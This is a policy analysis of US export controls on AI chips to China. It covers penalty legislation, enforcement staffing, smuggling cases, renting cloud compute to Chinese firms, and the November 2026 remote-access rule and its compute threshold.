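A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us, a site that tracks bills. Senators have introduced a matching bill, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*.

This would roughly halve the break-even chance for a broker who can pay, from 12% to 6.5%. It would make no difference to a shell company, which can't pay even the existing fine. The case for the bill therefore depends on its effect on established sellers, which are also the companies most likely to report their own mistakes. Peters told Congress that penalties might start at four times the transaction's value, but cautioned against discouraging companies from coming forward. BIS could limit that risk by promising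 a large, predictable discount for early disclosure.

Higher fines are also less useful if companies don't understand the rules. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. The year of confusion over the headquarters rule shows why companies need that guidance.

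Two other proposals fit the calculation better. One is a ten-year limit on bringing export control cases, which the same House committee backed 44 to 0, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The general limit is five years, and a lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. With a ten-year limit, a broker who made a shipment in 2025 could no longer expect to be safe by 2030.

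The House Select Committee on the CCP also wants chief executives to certify personally that high-risk licence applications are accurate and that they have tried to prevent diversion, with criminal liability for knowing or reckless falsehoods. This would make a named person liable instead of a company that may disappear. It would not cover sales that need no licence, such as a sale to a front company inside the United States.

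### Hiring more investigators

The evidence for more staff is stronger, although much of it comes from BIS, the agency that wants the money. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The Commerce Department's inspector general, which has no such interest, found that BIS had approved some checks for China and Hong Kong but never carried them out.

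Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Figures from Peters give this some support. In fiscal year 2025, the enforcement unit cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But the Cadence case accounts for about half of that $278 million, and another year might have no case like it. Agents who worked only on small smuggling companies could be worth employing even if they collected very little.

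The requested increase for enforcement is better compared with the price of the chips. At $179 million, it is almost exactly the price of the broker's one order. If the new agents stopped a few such orders a year, the money would be well spent even if BIS never collected any fines. They would also raise the chance of punishment for everyone they can reach, including people who can use a shell company to avoid a fine but not prison. Results would take time because BIS has to recruit and train the agents, and a case they open in 2027 may not reach court for years.

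### Why the chips rarely come back

Prosecutors in the Florida case told the court that 400 A100s had reached China. Law enforcement stopped two later attempts, involving 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s, and the government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s. In the Keelung case, 74 servers reached China and 56 never left Taiwan. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips lost and 448 stopped.

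An American court can order the forfeiture of a server in Shenzhen, but someone in China would have to seize it. The Chinese police have no reason to do so, because the present owner has broken no Chinese law. American investigators may also be unable to identify the owner, since the server may have passed through more than one dealer. Prosecutors can go after the smuggler's house and bank accounts instead, which takes away some of the profit but does not reduce China's computing power.

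The chips also lose much of their value before a trial is over. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, almost two years after the alleged rush of shipments in the spring of 2025. Any servers that reached China then will have been available to train models throughout that time, and newer chips will have overtaken them by the verdict.

A conviction can prevent future diversion by removing an experienced broker and deterring others. But an investigator who learns of a shipment of servers while it is in a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia may have to choose between having it seized at once and letting it move to identify the buyer. Letting it move may produce a stronger case, but if the servers cross into China, the government has probably lost them for good.

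## Renting computing power instead of selling chips

Once smuggled servers are running in China, American officials have no practical way to switch them off or get them back. If a Chinese customer rents servers over a network, their owner can end the rental. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the United States rent computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them hardware.

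The proposal relies on the provider's control over the computing power it rents out. The provider keeps the chips, records how much each customer uses, and can cut a customer off. How much of this control the US government can use depends on who the provider is and where it keeps its machines.

### Where the proposal came from

When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked for comments on foreign companies' use of controlled chips through cloud services. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised against a general ban on such use. They argued that controls on physical chips have to be blunt because nobody can limit what a buyer does with a chip after export. A few chips in China matter little, but someone can combine them with others into a cluster for military work. A cloud provider supplies computing power only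 from moment to moment, so it can treat customers differently and reverse a decision quickly.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) sets out a proposal for identity checks on any customer whose use reached 10^26 operations. The checks borrow from those that banks make on their customers. The threshold came from an executive order on AI that President Biden had just issued and that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the proposal, companies on the Entity List could not rent that much computing power, but other Chinese customers could. If the most powerful models turned out to be dangerous, the government could extend the ban to all of China at short notice.

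*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms what cloud providers could do for regulators: protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper is mostly about regulating AI developers, but its assessment of what is technically possible applies equally to export controls.

The research organization RAND published *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* in August 2025, days after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 to China. The paper proposed that renting replace sales, going further than Heim and Egan, who had wanted to keep renting available as a point of control.

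RAND notes that a seller can't recall a chip, and that the users and purposes of the data center it goes into may be unknown. A provider that rents out computing power can end access at any stage and screen customers for links to the Chinese military. It also meters customers' use to bill them. Each rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, while a company that owns its chips replaces them only every three to four years.

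RAND adds that renting would produce two streams of revenue, because Nvidia would sell the chips to an American cloud company, which would then rent them out. The benefit is smaller than this suggests, because the cloud company has to recover the price of the chips from the rent, so only its margin is extra. If chips are scarce, even the margin might not be extra, since the company could have rented the same chips to somebody else.

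### What a provider can see

Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied several companies' privacy policies to find out what a provider would know about such a customer:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
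| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers collect it | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and model | Usually not | The provider has nothing to check |

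A provider can be much surer of how many chips a customer used than of who the customer is. A shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, so Heim and Egan want providers to ask who ultimately owns each large customer. Large customers are hard to overlook. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so its sales staff would know about an order for 1,000.

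The provider can often work out what kind of job is running. When a customer trains a model, the chips exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world. A finished model that serves the public sends a steady stream of replies to many addresses and is usually less busy at night. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software told apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center, and nobody tried to disguise the jobs. Even a 5% error rate could lead a provider to report many honest customers.

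The provider will find it much harder to learn what the job is for. A bank's model for spotting fraud and a military model for choosing targets might produce the same traffic and bill. The provider can ask the customer to declare a purpose but, as Heim and Egan acknowledge, will struggle to verify the answer. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they have to, for example to comply with the law.

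Some cloud providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents the provider from seeing a customer's work. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to use it to prove particular facts about their work, such as which data they trained a model on, without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

A provider can easily cut off a customer because it controls the machines and the accounts. It can suspend a job, reduce the number of chips or close the account. It can't reliably pick out one forbidden model and leave the customer's other work running, because that would require looking at the code. Knowing when to act is harder. If a Chinese military laboratory poses as a logistics firm in Singapore, the provider has no reason to cut it off until someone discovers the deception.

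### Counting the computation

Since quantity is what the provider knows best, Heim and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", an estimate of how much calculation a customer could have done:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job actually achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilization, the Chinese company's 1,000 chips give

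1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

The provider can get the number of chips and the rental time from the bill, and the chips' speed from the manufacturer, but it has to measure or estimate utilization. If it can't do either, it can assume 100%, which gives an upper limit of about 8 × 10^24 operations. This is also the most that any single model could have received, since the customer may have used the operations to train one model or several.

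At 40% utilization, the rental would provide about 3% of the computation needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. Heim and Egan estimated that doing so in 60 days would take 48,000, which agrees with the formula, and would cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices.

The formula also helps to judge real rentals. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two that became public in late 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The table counts each of these chips as 2.5 H100s and assumes 40% utilization:

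| Rental | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-chip example | 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech | 5,750 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Tencent | 37,500 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

INF Tech's cluster would take about 500 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. By that measure, Tan seems too dismissive in considering it orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model. Training one would be slow for a company racing its competitors, but possible. Tencent's chips would pass the threshold in about 11 weeks if it used all of them for one model.

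The accounts are useful to a government only if someone collects them. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that the Commerce Department ask American providers every six months how much computing power they were supplying to each region. As of May 2026, King knew of no provider that shared such a figure with the public or the government (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026).

King therefore had to estimate how much computing power China rents, and arrived at a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals. The upper figure is roughly all the computing power available for commercial rent worldwide, so it is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end, which would be about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the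 end of 2025.

A provider could also misreport. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to their customers. They rate the method as moderately effective, but nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

### Who the provider is and where it keeps the chips

"Cloud provider" covers companies as different as Amazon and the Johor company, which has been buying its servers in order to rent them out. The scores below are rough judgments of how much control each arrangement gives the US government:

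| Arrangement | Custody | Legal reach | Records | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American provider in the United States | Strong: a thief or smuggler would have to get the chips out of the country | Strong over the company, but renting needs no export licence | Strong: American authorities can demand them | Strong: the company has to obey an American order |
| American provider abroad | Fairly strong: a local firm may control the building | Fairly strong: both American and local law apply | Fairly strong: local privacy law may get in the way | Fairly strong: the host government may object |
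| Foreign-owned provider abroad | Weak: the owner could divert the chips itself | Fair: mainly through the chips and future supplies | Weak: BIS needs the owner's consent or local help | Weak: the owner decides |

Tan finds that BIS has few means of restricting who uses the chips remotely under the first arrangement, because sales within the United States are not exports. The strong score comes from other laws. Heim and colleagues point to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad authority over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. A president willing to use it could probably stop a rental from a data center in the United States faster than one from a data center abroad.

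An American provider operating abroad is still an American company, and the 2018 CLOUD Act helps US authorities obtain data it stores in other countries. But the provider may not have physical possession of the chips. BIS recognized in its guidance on the repealed diffusion framework that separate companies may own the building, guard it, own the machines, manage their digital security and use the computing power. For example, if an American provider leases space in Johor, a local landlord's guards may control access to the chips.

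The argument is weakest for the Johor company, which could send the servers to Shenzhen itself. Renting prevents diversion by customers, because they never handle the servers, but it doesn't prevent diversion by the provider, which is what the authorities suspect in the Megaspeed case. Every safeguard against a dishonest buyer, from ownership checks to inspections, is still necessary when the buyer is a cloud company.

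American law reaches the Johor company mainly through its hardware. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s. The rule also applies if, after delivery, the chips change hands or the owner starts serving Chinese companies on this scale.

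That gives BIS a violation to punish, but BIS can't itself close a customer's account in Johor. It can threaten to block the next delivery, though this will worry a company that already has all the chips it wants less than one that plans to grow.

Restricting the computing service, rather than the chips, is harder still. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered a data center in China that already had its chips. BIS arguably had the authority to restrict the service if "U.S. persons" took part in selling it. Otherwise, BIS could not stop the data center from serving other Chinese customers.

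Chinese customers have reason to rent computing power where American control is weakest. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centers in third countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, American providers might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners outside its rules. Strict conditions on Amazon could therefore send business to companies like Megaspeed, unless the conditions on foreign providers were at least as strict.

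Marc Seal, who runs an AI company called Sortium, argues the opposite in DC Journal. Seal says that well-run clouds in third countries already verify users, log access and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and that Huawei will take the market if American technology leaves Southeast Asia. Seal fairly describes what a good provider can do. Seal also asks the government to fund auditors properly, which is sensible because a customer's log-in records are of little use if the provider has secretly sold the servers.

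### What a cut-off cannot take back

Even a completely honest provider supplies computing power, which is what the controls are meant to limit. A rented H100 trains a model as well as a smuggled one, and perhaps better, because its owner can get it repaired. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but rented compute is more than enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence.

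For a while, Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could lawfully buy. When King was writing, the United States reportedly let each approved customer buy up to 75,000 H200s and barred sales of Blackwells, but it did not limit how many Blackwells a Chinese company could rent. Rental was then more a way around the sales limits than a controlled substitute for sales.

Still, a rental that ends undermines the controls much less than a sale. If the Chinese company had bought its 1,000 H100s and used them at the same rate for four years, it would have got about 16 times as much computation as in its 90-day rental. The provider can withhold that additional computation by declining to renew, but if it renews every time over those four years, the customer gets as much as if it had bought the chips.

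The timing of a cut-off also matters. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so if the provider closes the account on day 45, the customer can take the latest copy to another provider and carry on, having lost some time. If the provider discovers on day 91 that the customer was working for the military, it is too late, because the customer could already have downloaded the model. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send to Shanghai in under six minutes.

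BIS has recognized that a trained model can be moved even if the chips stay in place. According to the law firm Fenwick, its January 2026 policy on licensed sales to China requires exporters to verify that recipients and their remote users will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone they haven't disclosed to BIS. The rule relies on recipients and users keeping that promise, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and a provider cannot delete existing copies by closing an account.

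Cutting off a customer's access to rented chips does more harm if the customer also uses them to run its finished model. A company with millions of users needs computing power every day, so its service would slow down or stop. But it could move the model to other hardware, including Chinese chips, since a leading model can run on chips that aren't good enough to train one. The provider's leverage therefore depends on how quickly the customer can find another supplier.

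### Dependence on American computing power

Heim and Egan expected a blanket ban on renting to drive customers away from American providers, shift demand to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. CSET gave BIS similar reasons for leaving American cloud services uncontrolled, and added that controls would make the United States lose sight of what Chinese developers were doing. It also thought few Chinese companies were seeking controlled chips through American providers, as long as the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained fairly small. King's estimates suggest that demand for rented chips has since become substantial, though many of the providers are not American.

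Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will push it to make better ones. Renting computing power to Chinese developers would also relieve this pressure, since a developer who can rent Blackwells has less reason to struggle with a Huawei chip.

Several analysts doubt that selling chips creates dependence. Supporters of sales hope to keep Chinese developers using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, but CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) concludes that lasting dependence is unlikely. Hiscott (2025), in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, argues that trying to win loyalty to software by selling hardware is a strategy borrowed from 5G that misunderstands how AI works. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says that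 Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' chips, and recommends renting out computing power as a source of more lasting leverage.

That recommendation needs some care, because software that runs on any chip would also make it easier for rental customers to leave American providers. They could leave sooner than a company that owns its chips, since they have no hardware to write off. They stay mostly because China doesn't have enough good chips, and that reason would weaken as Chinese factories caught up, regardless of the contract.

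A more direct argument is that renting speeds up China's AI. King calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power. Tan describes the concern that Chinese developers could use rented computing power to match American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and then win customers from American companies around the world.

The two arguments are about different industries, so both could be right. Renting may slow Huawei's chip business while speeding up Alibaba's model development. Which effect matters more depends largely on how long the AI contest lasts. The computing power that China can use now is the main concern if the next two or three years are decisive, while a contest lasting decades gives more reason to care about how fast China learns to make its own chips.

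Tan reports the argument that Washington could use this leverage only once, because a sudden cut-off would encourage Beijing to make itself independent. Beijing could also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths before both sides backed down. China still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry relies.

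### Would Chinese companies accept a service that can be cut off?

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so the risk of losing access has not deterred some of China's largest technology companies. But they could not lawfully buy those chips, and a company that could might not accept the same risk.

Chinese customers have also sought to reduce the risk of losing access. According to Tan, they have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. This undermines part of RAND's case, because a customer with a seven-year contract renews it less often than the owner of a chip replaces it. A provider could still break the contract if the American government ordered it to, and many contracts presumably allow for that, but doing so would be more confrontational than a routine negotiation.

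Surveillance also deters Chinese developers from renting computing power from American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. For American officials, one attraction of renting to Chinese developers is the chance to learn what they are doing. But this gives developers with valuable code a reason to go elsewhere or to insist on confidential computing, which would remove much of the intelligence benefit.

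The Chinese government may decide for its companies whether they rent computing power from American providers. It has increasingly required technology companies to use Chinese chips. It also limits imports of the H200, and is unlikely to be comfortable with an arrangement in which American companies keep the chips and can cut off access to them. If the United States offered only rentals on American soil, some Chinese companies would probably accept for work that isn't sensitive. The military laboratories that most concern Washington would be among the last to rent under their own names.

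American providers could make renting more attractive to Chinese companies by offering long contracts, strong privacy protections and a promise not to interrupt service for political reasons, but each of these would give up some of the control that is supposed to make renting safer than selling. A contract designed to preserve that control would be short-term, identify the customer's owners and let the provider stop service at once if American rules changed. A Chinese company would compare those terms with offers from providers in places such as Malaysia or Japan.

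## Preventing misuse of rented compute

For years before the United States restricted the practice in November 2026, Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy. Most known rentals were lawful, and some customers were among China's largest companies. A provider therefore has to find out who owns each customer and add up how much computing power its Chinese customers use, rather than rely on spotting the fake papers and shell companies that smugglers use.

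### The known rentals

The smallest cases involved American clouds. In August 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found that at least 11 organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid an intermediary 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an account with access to A100s and H100s. At $4 an hour per chip, that would rent one eight-chip server for about five weeks. Amazon's customer in such a deal is the intermediary, so Amazon may never learn about the university.

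The *Wall Street Journal* reported INF Tech's much larger rental in November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by Inspur. Inspur was on the Entity List, but Aivres was not. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat made the chips available to INF Tech, which never owned them.

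The *Financial Times* revealed Tencent's contracts the following month. The provider was Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing data into AI data centers, and Tencent dealt with it through a third party. Tencent had been on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, but being on that list does not by itself trigger an export licence requirement.

The largest single rental may be in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American clouds by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The group thinks this is most of what China rents from American clouds, and that those clouds provide about 13% of China's total remote access. If so, China's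 rentals worldwide would total at least 460,000 Blackwells, or more than a million H100-equivalents. That is above the low end of King's estimate from May, and close to ChinaTalk's figure for what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Some of ByteDance's American rentals may be unrelated to Chinese AI development. Rogelberg points out that the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs its own computing power.

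### Why the rentals were lawful

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad. A customer who logged in to a machine and received only the results of a calculation received none of these.

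INF Tech, Tencent and Shenzhen University could therefore rent chips without a licence. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider might need a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. None of the reports on these rentals established such a use.

BIS has since cast some doubt on the older arrangements, though Morrison Foerster considers its assertions contestable. In the November rule, BIS describes the existing headquarters requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies based in D:5 countries. BIS might use that wording to argue that a provider who bought servers specifically to fill one Chinese customer's order needed a licence all along. The provider could answer that it owned and kept the servers, and that BIS had said for more than a decade that renting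 out computing power was not an export. The provider's argument seems stronger, at least if it disclosed its plans to its suppliers.

### What section 744.24 controls

The remote-access part of the November 2026 rule is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

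The controlled act is still the supply of hardware. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of a research firm's findings, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is misleading shorthand. Wiley says the rule narrows rather than overturns BIS's old position on cloud services. An engineer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Johor has not imported anything, and BIS acts against the arrangement through the people who supply or own the server.

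"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, so a seller who avoids asking about the data center's customers runs the same risk as one who avoids asking about its power supply. The requirement also applies to later sales of the chips. It removes the exemption that normally applies to foreign-made products containing only a small share of American parts, so a manufacturer abroad can't escape the rule by building a controlled chip into a larger machine.

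#### The threshold in chips

Computing power counts as significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s and stay below the threshold. That many chips would fill about 95 servers and cost roughly $23 million. Each Blackwell counts as about two and a half H100s, so the limit for Blackwells is around 300 chips.

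This is a low threshold compared with what a leading developer uses. At 40% utilization, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Heim and Egan wanted identity checks in 2023. They are enough for running a finished model, adapting an existing one or trying out new training methods. The table applies the threshold to the known rentals, with the same conversion for Blackwells:

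| Rental | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Position under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, if it used one server | 8 | 0.01 | Too small to count alone |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 5,750 | 8 | Provider needs a licence to continue |
| Tencent in Japan | 37,500 | 49 | Provider needs a licence to continue |
| ByteDance in the United States | 150,000 | 198 | Not covered |

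The rule is less clear about which customers' use a provider must add together. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own limit, ten Chinese start-ups could each rent 700 H100s from the same building. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for computing power provided to Chinese companies in general, and suggests separating the machines that serve them from those that serve everyone else. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful provider should use one total for all its Chinese customers.

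#### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A provider with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 400 in Bangkok would be over the limit if the two sites were linked, but not if they were separate.

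The distinction makes sense for training, because a customer can't easily train a large model on machines that don't work together, but it makes less sense for running finished models. A company can serve half its users from Johor and half from Bangkok without linking the sites, so a provider could divide its Chinese business among ten unlinked buildings and supply ten times the threshold.

#### Existing services and later changes

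A data center may start serving Chinese companies long after its chips arrive. If that takes the data center over the threshold, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had no part in the original sale. If the Johor company truthfully told its supplier that it had no Chinese customers, it would still have to go back to BIS before signing up Tencent six months later.

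Services that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Providers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. This is a weaker threat than a fine, especially for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS has also threatened host governments, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences.

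The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services, so providers have to prepare for the current version even if they expect BIS to change the threshold. Shipments already in transit on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

#### The exception for recommender systems

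The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations.

However, the same chips can train a language model, and a provider may not be able to tell the difference from traffic patterns, because recommenders also need training and may produce similar machine behavior when they are trained. A provider that relies on the exception should at least keep the exempt work on separate machines, get a written description of it, and ask questions if the customer's use changes.

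### American data centers at home and abroad

Section 744.24 has no general exemption for American companies. The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent covers only the separate licence requirement for five countries. Amazon can use that exemption to equip its own data center in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it knows that the site will provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold. It would need the same licence for such a site in Germany or Japan, where the five-country requirement doesn't apply.

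The rule does not cover chips in the United States, although its introduction refers to data centers "wherever located". The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American cloud company does none of these when it installs chips at home. Even if TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, sending them to Texas is an import. The summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also refers to "overseas" data centers, and in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau gives the aim as preventing circumvention through third countries.

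Under this rule, ByteDance can therefore keep renting any amount of compute from American clouds in the United States without a licence. Rogelberg adds that Chinese companies can also use chips in the United States by building data centers there through subsidiaries.

### What a provider has to do

Suppose the Johor company now has its first 2,400 H100s running and wants to stay below the threshold. It has three large customers:

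| Customer | H100s rented | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A game studio in Singapore, owned by a company in Hangzhou | 400 | Yes, because of its parent |
| A bank in Hong Kong | 250 | Yes, because the EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China |
| A software company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners | 500 | Not on the face of it |

**Finding the ultimate parent.** If the company had relied on billing addresses, it would have counted only the bank. BIS expects data centers to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, which is broader than asking for the parent's name. A Chinese minority shareholder doesn't bring a customer under the licence requirement, but may be a reason to check who really runs it. The company should repeat the check when a customer renews or changes hands, since the studio might have had a different owner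 when it first signed up.

The company could record its findings in the same format as the list of remote users that the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires for licensed sales to China, so that it could attach them to a licence application.

The studio and the bank together have 650 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 10.3 million. The company should count chips across all its linked sites, including those a customer has reserved but not yet switched on, because the customer could start using them overnight. It should also set its own limit below the legal one, perhaps at 600 H100s, to leave room for mistakes. At 650, it has already passed that limit and should stop taking Chinese customers while it looks more closely at the others.

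The rule covers indirect access, so the company has to ask whether the software firm resells access to its 500 chips. The firm rents 200 of them to a start-up in Shenzhen, which brings the total to 850 H100s and a TPP of about 13.5 million, over the threshold.

Cloud providers can see some signs of resale without reading their customers' code. A customer may rent far more computing power than its own business could use, or its account may suddenly receive log-ins from several unrelated companies. Customers can disguise their internet addresses, so the contract should also forbid resale without permission and require resellers to name their own customers. Amazon would have needed that naming requirement to learn that Shenzhen University was a reseller's customer.

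A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Each provider would see only its own bill. It could ask the customer to declare its other rentals but couldn't easily check the answer. BIS could check more easily if it collected usage figures by ultimate parent company from many providers, much as Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 for regional totals. Splitting rentals across providers, like using unlinked buildings, works poorly for training one big model but well for running finished ones.

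The company should refuse a new order that would take it over the threshold, or get a licence first. The start-up in Shenzhen is a harder case because it is already using the chips. The safest course is to suspend the resold access at once, keep the records and get legal advice on telling BIS. If the company waited until the contract ended, it would be continuing the service with full knowledge of the facts. If there are signs of work for weapons or military intelligence, the company should stop the service however few chips the customer uses, because the older restrictions on those uses have no 12 million threshold.

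These measures are easier to carry out if the contract allows them. A provider that has promised a large customer seven years of uninterrupted service will hesitate to suspend it on suspicion, so the contract needs a clause that lets the provider suspend access when it can't confirm who is using the machines.

None of this helps if the provider diverts the chips itself, as investigators suspect Megaspeed did.

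### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS based section 744.24 on its existing powers over hardware. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Lawler sponsored, would also let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In January 2026, the House passed the present bill by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. In early November, American law still did not restrict cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

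The bill would still be useful now that the November rule is in force. With power over access, BIS could require a licence for a Chinese company to use chips in Texas, which it can't do under section 744.24. It could also penalize an overseas provider for continuing a service after the deadline, whether or not the provider wanted more chips. And the bill would strengthen BIS's legal position if a company challenged its use of hardware controls to regulate a service.

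The bill would allow BIS to restrict access but would not require it to. If a future administration did not use this power, ByteDance's American rentals would continue as before.

### The argument over restricting cloud access

The best argument for the rule is consistency, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent the same server in Malaysia that the headquarters rule stopped it from buying. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension" of the earlier one. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule would close loopholes that China had exploited for years.

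Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, Rogelberg reports. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole. Renting chips does give a customer the same computing power as owning them in the short term, but a renter, unlike a buyer, can't count on still having it next year.

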